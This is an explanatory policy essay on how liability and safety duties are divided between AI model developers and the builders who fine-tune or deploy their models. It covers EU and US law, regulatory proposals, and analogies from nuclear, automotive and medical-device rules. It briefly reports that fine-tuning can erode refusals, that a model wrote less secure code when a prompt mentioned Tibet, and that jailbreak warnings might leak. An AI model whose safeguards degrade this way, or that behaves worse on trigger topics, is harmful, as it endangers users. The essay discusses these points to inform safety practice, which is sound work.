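The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people injured by a product claim compensation. The directive applies through national laws to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Not knowing how a model fails is therefore a much weaker excuse than in an ordinary negligence case.

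The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for its defects, including those caused by a component. The component's manufacturer can also be liable if it consented to the integration and the component made the product defective. If a counselling app harms a user because of a fault in the language model, the user could in principle claim against the app maker, the model's developer or both. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the app's design or the app maker's instructions.

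Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. This test fits the evidence on fine-tuning much better than a compute threshold does. A fine-tune that took a few hours could count as substantial if it made the model dangerous. The European Commission states that its AI Act guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a builder far below their one-third compute threshold can't use it to defeat a liability claim.

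Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. This is easier to prove for a car with new seats and faulty brakes than for a language model, where fine-tuning on database queries may change the same parameters that produce refusals. The modifier would have to show that the original model failed in the same way, which requires a copy of the original and a test that reproduces the fault. A modifier who used a hosted model that the provider has since retired may be unable to do this.

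The directive partly makes up for the knowledge that injured people lack. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be sound. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to use other laws.

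It also exempts free and open-source software that its maker supplies outside any commercial activity. A company that builds a model released this way into a commercial product becomes liable for it and can't expect the volunteers who made the model to share the cost.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model. A builder that uses 10²² operations to fine-tune a frontier model is therefore not a frontier developer, even though the model's total is above the threshold.

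SB 53 has no separate rule for distillation. A student model trained with the 9 × 10²³ operations calculated above would use far too little compute to be covered, whatever its teacher was. Developers covered by the law must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. These reports may help builders, but the most detailed duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and concern catastrophic risks. A company making a hiring tool would learn little about unfair rankings from such a report.

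New York's legislature addressed distillation in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025. That version covered a "student" model distilled from a frontier model if the student's computing cost more than $5 million. Legislators recognised that a student can gain dangerous skills with less computing than a frontier model needs. Students below the threshold would still not have been covered, and the state would have had to prove where an unlicensed student's training data came from. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, so the June text is better evidence of legislators' concerns than of developers' current obligations. Mondaq reported in April 2026 that the final law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

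### Proposals for dividing responsibility

In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) argued that a developer who wants to sell a model for hiring, medicine or other high-risk uses should have to give the builder the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The builder would then be fully responsible, and it could test the model without limit inside the finished product. Regulators would have to deal with only one company.

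This proposal is attractive because whoever is responsible would also have the relevant knowledge. In light of later evidence, it looks less complete than it did in 2022. Access to weights has helped testers less than many people expected, and a model that leaves its developer's servers loses the external safeguards there. Engler acknowledged that transferring models would probably make deliberate misuse slightly worse. The documentation may be the more valuable half of the proposal.

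In *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es, the founder of the website-building system Drupal argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Model developers control training and release, and sites that distribute models control the information about where a file came from. Product builders control permissions and human approval, and users control deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where car makers, drivers and bars each have legal duties.

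Control is a good basis for responsibility when a builder can prevent harm without understanding its cause. If an agent might delete articles from a website, the builder can require a person to approve every deletion without knowing why the model would attempt one. Control is a weaker basis for a counselling app, where the replies themselves can cause harm and a person can't approve each one in time. The builder controls whether to launch the app, but it can't make that decision well unless someone tells it what the model gets wrong.

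Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare three approaches that governments could combine.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | A regulator can act against the company that made the risky change | Thousands of varied companies, many without the access or expertise to comply |
| Require upstream developers to limit the risks of modification | Few companies, with more resources | Hard to apply to open weights; may lead developers to forbid useful changes |
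| Clarify negligence law or issue voluntary guidance | Little new burden | Guidance is easy to ignore; injured people struggle to prove what went wrong |

They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and requiring upstream developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. Governments would watch for harm from modified models before regulating the builders. The researchers found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, perhaps because reports of misuse rarely establish whether someone had modified the model. The small number of cases is a reason to be cautious about expensive new rules, but it is weak evidence that modifications are harmless.

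If direct regulation proves necessary, Williams and colleagues would limit it to builders that modify an already regulated model. A builder would be covered if it had knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards, or had other reason to believe its changes could create unacceptable risk. It would have to register and then show either that the risk had not risen too far or that it had dealt with the risk.

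This is better aimed than a compute threshold alone, but it depends on what the builder knows. A company that fine-tunes on harmless data and never tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests has not knowingly altered anything, while a more careful company that runs the test and finds the damage would be covered. Regulators could reduce this incentive to avoid testing by requiring a short safety test after any fine-tuning of a regulated model, which would cost much less than a full risk assessment.

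### How a weak rule can backfire

Rules for one company can also change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with a mathematical model of an upstream developer and a downstream one. The upstream developer first raises the product's safety from zero to β₀, and the downstream developer then raises it to β₁. They share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. In the simplest version, their profits are

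upstream: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

downstream: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the upstream developer's share, and c₀ and c₁ set the cost of improving safety. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, then without regulation each company adds 0.25, the point where another small improvement would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue. The product reaches 0.5. If the law requires only the downstream developer to reach at least 0.49, the upstream developer can stop investing, because its partner must make up the difference and still earns just enough to stay in business. The table keeps the equal split and uses two sets of legal minimums from the paper's proofs.

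| Legal minimum | Upstream work (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, downstream only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but the downstream developer loses almost all its profit. Less than a third of that lost profit goes to its supplier. Most of the rest disappears because it costs more for one company to do all the safety work than for two to share it. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires. A minimum can't backfire this way if it is at or above the level the product would have reached anyway. Regulators rarely know that level, so they could set a weak rule while believing it was strict.

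Requiring both companies to invest a minimum amount in safety works better here, doubling safety and raising both companies' profits. Each company gains when the other invests more, but neither can trust the other to do so without a rule. In Fast Company Middle East, the study's lead author argues that it is a mistake to look for the single party best placed to prevent harm.

The AI Act gives duties to both upstream developers and builders, but for most general-purpose models the upstream duties cover documentation and copyright and do not set a minimum level of safety. The theory therefore gives some reason to worry about rules that fall mainly on builders. But it is only a theory, and it assumes that customers pay for safety. If they don't, the upstream developer has little voluntary safety work to cut back.

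The model also assumes that safety is a single quantity and that the downstream developer can see exactly how safe the AI model is when it arrives. In practice, developers often can't see this. A developer that expected an AI model with a safety level of 0.25 but received one at zero might do the same work it would have done at 0.25, and believe it had met the legal minimum when it was only halfway there.

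## What would close the gap

Builders who can't tell how safe a model is when they receive it need either better information or a way of working that depends less on that information. Nuclear operators, carmakers and medical device makers have long relied on designs they did not create, and each industry has rules for doing so.

### The nuclear design authority

A nuclear plant may run for 40 years or more, and in that time its engineers retire and some of its suppliers merge or close. The IAEA's *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003) addresses this problem.

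When a nuclear plant starts up, its designers hand over much of what they know in documents, but INSAG-19 warns that most of the highly specialised knowledge stays with them. Anyone who later changes the plant needs to know what compromises and assumptions the designers made, and why. INSAG-19 therefore recommends a design authority, a body inside the operating company that must approve every design change and has formal access to the knowledge behind the design. For systems it doesn't know in detail, the authority can appoint "responsible designers", often the original suppliers, who have a formal duty to maintain their specialised knowledge.

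*Design Authority Capability* (2025), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, adds that the design authority should report to the company's board and be independent of the people who run the plant. It should have the power to reject changes and to recommend suspending operations. The operator also needs a plan in case a responsible designer goes bankrupt or changes owner.

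An AI builder could copy much of this cheaply. A small company might need only one engineer with the authority to stop a release, who would approve each new fine-tune, model change or added tool. Before the Chernobyl accident, the reactor's designer warned other plants about the control rods, but little changed, so the power to act on a warning may matter as much as receiving it.

The knowledge is much harder to copy. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a design authority to understand in detail the reasons for the design and to be able to reproduce the design calculations, usually with the designer's help. No such calculation exists for a language model's refusals. The nearest substitute is to reproduce the developer's test results, which a builder can do only if the developer shares the tests.

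The nuclear arrangement also assumes that the operator controls changes. A provider that alters a hosted model without notice bypasses any design authority its customers have. Aviation may be a better comparison for hosted models. INSAG-19 points out that an aircraft manufacturer needs a regulator's certificate for each type it makes, so responsibility for the design is clearer than in the nuclear industry, where the operator is often the only organisation with an overview of the whole plant. A company with downloaded weights is closer to the nuclear operator.

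Even in the nuclear industry, the role may be hard for new or small operators, and harder still for those that buy a finished plant, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Many AI builders are also new and small, and anyone who downloads a model receives it finished.

### The informed customer

Britain also expects nuclear operators to be "intelligent customers" of their contractors. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as the ability to recognise when work is necessary, specify it, supervise it and judge the result. An operator that hires a contractor to prepare a safety case doesn't have to be able to do the detailed analysis itself, but it must understand the limits of that analysis and be able to challenge the contractor's work.

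AI builders can realistically meet this standard. A company can ask whether the developer ran its safety tests with external safeguards switched on, or only in English, without knowing how to train a frontier model. Many of Gao and colleagues' interviewees trusted the developer, and asking questions like these would be an improvement.

ONR writes that decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents, including the Buncefield oil depot explosion in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010. These examples show that poor oversight can be dangerous, but not how many accidents good oversight prevents. Inspectors also enforce the British duty, and a nuclear operator must keep adequate staff and money as a condition of its licence. Most AI builders need no licence, and their supplier may be able to ignore their questions.

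### Car parts with stated assumptions

A chip maker often designs a part before it knows which car will contain it. The ISO 26262 standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), calls such a part a safety element out of context and includes guidance on developing one.

The supplier assumes how a carmaker will use the part, derives safety requirements from those assumptions, and designs and tests the part to meet them. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) says the assumptions can cover timing, communication protocols and safety mechanisms elsewhere in the vehicle. The supplier also writes a safety manual on how to integrate and test the part. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a manual by the chip maker Microchip, says that whoever builds the part into a system must verify and fulfil every assumption. Renesas, another chip maker, describes starting an impact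 analysis when an assumption doesn't fit the new system.

Suppose a braking fault becomes dangerous after 50 milliseconds. A chip detects the fault within 10 milliseconds, and its manual assumes that the rest of the system reacts within another 30, for a safe total of 40. If the same chip is used in a new car whose brakes take 45 milliseconds to react, the total is 55, which is unsafe. An engineer can find this out by adding the two times.

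AI developers could also publish the assumptions behind their tests, for example that they tested a model in five languages, in conversations of up to 20 turns, without tools and with an input classifier running. A builder could then check its own product against each of these. Disclosing the classifier could be especially valuable, given how badly Mythos 5 did in browsing tests without safeguards.

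But listing the conditions under which a developer tested a model doesn't show that the model is safe under them. A brake chip used as its manual describes should meet its timing limit unless hardware fails, and engineers can estimate how often that happens. A language model, by contrast, can fail well within its tested range. Its developer also doesn't know which conditions to list. DeepSeek, for example, probably wouldn't have thought to warn that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet.

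Carmakers have had trouble with this approach too. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) discusses the difficulty of dividing safety work between carmakers, their suppliers and chip makers. For AI, the approach suits wrapping best, because fine-tuning a model changes the part itself.

### Medical software of unknown provenance

The medical-device standard IEC 62304 includes rules for software that the manufacturer knows little about, which it calls "software of unknown provenance" (SOUP). The term covers ready-made software not developed for medical devices and older software without adequate development records. The manufacturer must record the exact version it uses. Where a failure could contribute to harm, it must also study any list of known faults that the supplier publishes for that version. For software that could injure someone, the manufacturer must specify what the SOUP has to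 do and what hardware and other software the SOUP needs. The manufacturer also plans for updates and the end of support.

When the manufacturer decides how strict its process should be, it must assume the software will fail and consider which safeguards outside the software would prevent harm. This is a sensible starting point for a language model, because nobody can estimate its rate of rare failures well.

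Of the three industries' rules, these are probably the most useful to builders on open-weight models, because they don't depend on the supplier's cooperation. But they fit language models less well than ordinary software. An ordinary fault list might include a crash in version 2.3 when a date is missing, whereas a language model's faults are usually tendencies that appear only in some conversations. Fine-tuning also turns the SOUP into something new. The manufacturer then has good records of the last stage of training but few of the earlier stages, and other users' experience with the original no longer fully applies.

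### Safety cards and fresh tests

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models that would record much of what current model cards leave out. Developers would disclose the base model and any other model whose answers or judgements shaped the new one, and whether that influence affected the new model's skills, style or refusals. They would also report how the model responded to harmful requests made directly, through role-play, or gradually over several turns. Finally, they would list known failures and what they did not test.

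The card applies to only one release. Anyone who fine-tunes, merges or distils the model must update or replace the card after new tests. They may refer to the original card but not copy it word for word. The evidence on fine-tuning supports this rule, because an old card could make a weakened model look safe.

The original developer does most of the initial work, which should be modest because it already has the information. A company that distilled a rival's model without permission would have a stronger reason to refuse, since filling in the provenance section honestly would mean admitting what it did. The section is therefore least reliable for models copied this way, which are the ones builders most need it for.

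No study has shown that these cards prevent harm, and Chae and colleagues list how to measure their effect as an open question. They respond to the objection that disclosure rules often fail to help consumers by noting that builders are more technically skilled. That is true, but few of the builders whom Gao and colleagues interviewed mentioned reading about a model before using it. The template also makes measured safety results optional. Most builders would find failure rates more useful than a history of influences, although they can measure some of those rates themselves and can't discover the history by testing.

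The case for testing again after every modification is much stronger. Zhang and colleagues' five passes of maths training raised Llama's compliance with harmful prompts from 1.5 to 7.6 percent. A builder that gave the model 330 independent harmful prompts before and after that training would have about a 97 percent chance of detecting the rise. The builder pays for these tests, but they take little time for a small model. If they reveal damage, the builder can often restore the refusals with further training. A builder might still avoid testing for fear that knowing about a fault will increase its liability.

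Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* draws on a workshop the non-profit held with GitHub in April 2024. It makes the original developer primarily responsible for safety evaluations and gives those who adapt the model or build apps a supporting role. It suggests that developers fine-tune their own model to behave as badly as possible before releasing it, which would give builders some idea of how easily its safety training breaks. After a modification, though, the builder has to lead the evaluations, because the original developer usually doesn't have the modified model. The guidance is based on what the workshop participants thought sensible and includes no data on whether the measures work.

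### Contracts for test results and warnings

A company that pays for a model can ask for more than the public documents contain. A useful contract would entitle the company to test results for its kind of product, with and without external safeguards. The contract would also require prompt notice of serious faults, advance notice of changes, and temporary access to retired versions so the company can investigate old failures.

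British law already requires similar warnings for equipment used at work. According to ONR, suppliers must tell customers if they discover that the equipment's design creates a serious risk. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks, so a provider can set up a system for sending warnings.

Extending it to all builders would be riskier. If a provider told 1,000 customers about an unfixed jailbreak and each had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be

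1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The provider could reduce this risk by telling builders which products are affected and what temporary precaution to take, without revealing the jailbreak. It might still refuse because its test results contain trade secrets or could help someone sue it.

The provider bears the cost of answering questions and will probably pass it on in its prices. Evidence from older industries is mixed on whether licensing contracts transfer enough knowledge, and there seems to be no study of whether AI builders with better contracts make safer products.

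Small builders, which usually have to accept standard terms, could bargain together and share what they learn. Nuclear operators with similar reactors already do something like this through owners' groups. Builders on open-weight models often have no contract beyond the licence. Some developers require an account before download so they can send warnings to users, but those warnings don't reach people who got the model from someone else.

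### Sharing safety data and earlier versions

Upstream developers could also share the examples they used for safety training, or snapshots of the model from before and after it. The original examples may be of little use for ordinary refusals, since Zhang and colleagues needed only one generic example. The data could be more useful for behaviour a builder wouldn't think to test, such as careful replies to someone in distress.

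The best evidence for sharing comes from Shang and colleagues' distillation experiments. Access to the teacher's probabilities and safety prompts made the student's safety more durable, though the teacher was a very small model.

Snapshots would help a builder tell whether training had removed a fault or only suppressed it. They are also the most dangerous material to share, because a thief could misuse a helpful-only version without any fine-tuning. Private tests lose much of their value once they circulate, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Safety data can also contain confidential conversations or reveal methods a competitor would like to copy.

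An easier compromise would be for developers to keep their test material private and share only the results. A provider that fine-tunes a hosted model for a customer could run its own safety tests on the new version and report what changed. For open-weight models, an independent laboratory could hold several developers' private tests and run them on builders' models for a fee. Builders would learn how their models failed without seeing every prompt, though they would have to trust the laboratory with their weights.

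### Opening the training data

Fully open training data would let builders search for the source of a fault, check whether their test questions appeared in training, and see whether two suppliers had used the same material. Partnership on AI names Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia as more open than Llama.

Some evidence suggests that access to training data helps people find safety problems. Searching the training data was one of the most useful methods in Anthropic's auditing game. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse by checking LAION-5B, a list of links to web images that developers had used to train image generators. They could check the list because it was public. LAION, which published the list, took it down and later released a cleaned version.

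The same case shows why a developer might keep its data closed. Publishing a dataset can spread illegal or dangerous material and expose the developer to claims from copyright holders and people whose personal details are in the data. Partnership on AI suggests making data available for research and auditing, which could mean giving access only to approved people. That would avoid some of these risks and still let an auditor search the data on a builder's behalf.

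The developer pays to clean and host the training data, and builders need tools to use it. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama-3.1-8B. Even with a good search tool, builders find only what they think to look for, and models still surprise developers who have full access to their own training data.

### A hospital supplier

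Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 old records and their summaries, and a hospital doctor must approve every draft. The table lists what the company should do, apart from meeting its legal duties.

| Task | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Ask the model's developer | Which other models shaped it; what medical text went into its training or was filtered out; known faults with numbers and long documents; test results without external safeguards; where the developer will post warnings |
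| Test | The original and fine-tuned versions on the same records; missing allergies, wrong doses and invented appointments; different patient groups; hidden instructions in records; replies to mentions of self-harm; leaks of patients' details; the finished tool with doctors using it |
| Record | A checksum of the downloaded file, its licence and card; the fine-tuning data and settings; test results for every release; who approved it; questions the developer did not answer |
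| Monitor | Doctors' corrections; near misses; changes in patients or record formats; the developer's notices and new research on the original model |

Some of the general advice needs changing for this product. Chae and colleagues' card has a box for whether a model avoids giving treatment instructions. That makes sense for a public chatbot, but a discharge summary has to state the patient's treatment correctly, and leaving out doses to be cautious would be dangerous.

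If 3,000 realistic test drafts contained no serious error, the 95 percent upper bound on the serious error rate would be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a group of hospitals that discharges 200 patients a day could have about 73 serious errors a year in its drafts. If doctors caught 90 percent, about seven would still reach patients' records. The company can measure how many errors doctors catch by adding deliberate mistakes to drafts in a trial without real patients. It should repeat the trial later, because doctors may read less carefully once the tool has been right for months.

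Monitoring can detect common faults quickly. If doctors normally correct the medication list in 4 percent of drafts, the hospitals would expect about 56 corrections in a week of 1,400 discharges. A rise to 6 percent would produce about 84. The weekly count typically varies by about seven by chance, so the company would probably notice the increase within a week. It could then run the same records through the original model and earlier releases to see whether its latest fine-tuning caused the increase.

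The company still wouldn't know what the original developer had seen in abandoned runs or earlier snapshots. It couldn't tell whether the public medical questions in its tests had also been in the pretraining data. Nor could it rule out a fault that appeared only with one rare drug name. If the developer ignored its questions, the company would have no contract to enforce. Asking outsiders to investigate would also be difficult, because the fine-tuned model might reveal patients' details.

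A developer could reduce the effect of some of these unknowns by giving the model less to do. For example, ordinary software could copy allergies and medications directly from the patient's record into a discharge summary, and the language model would write only the account of the hospital stay.
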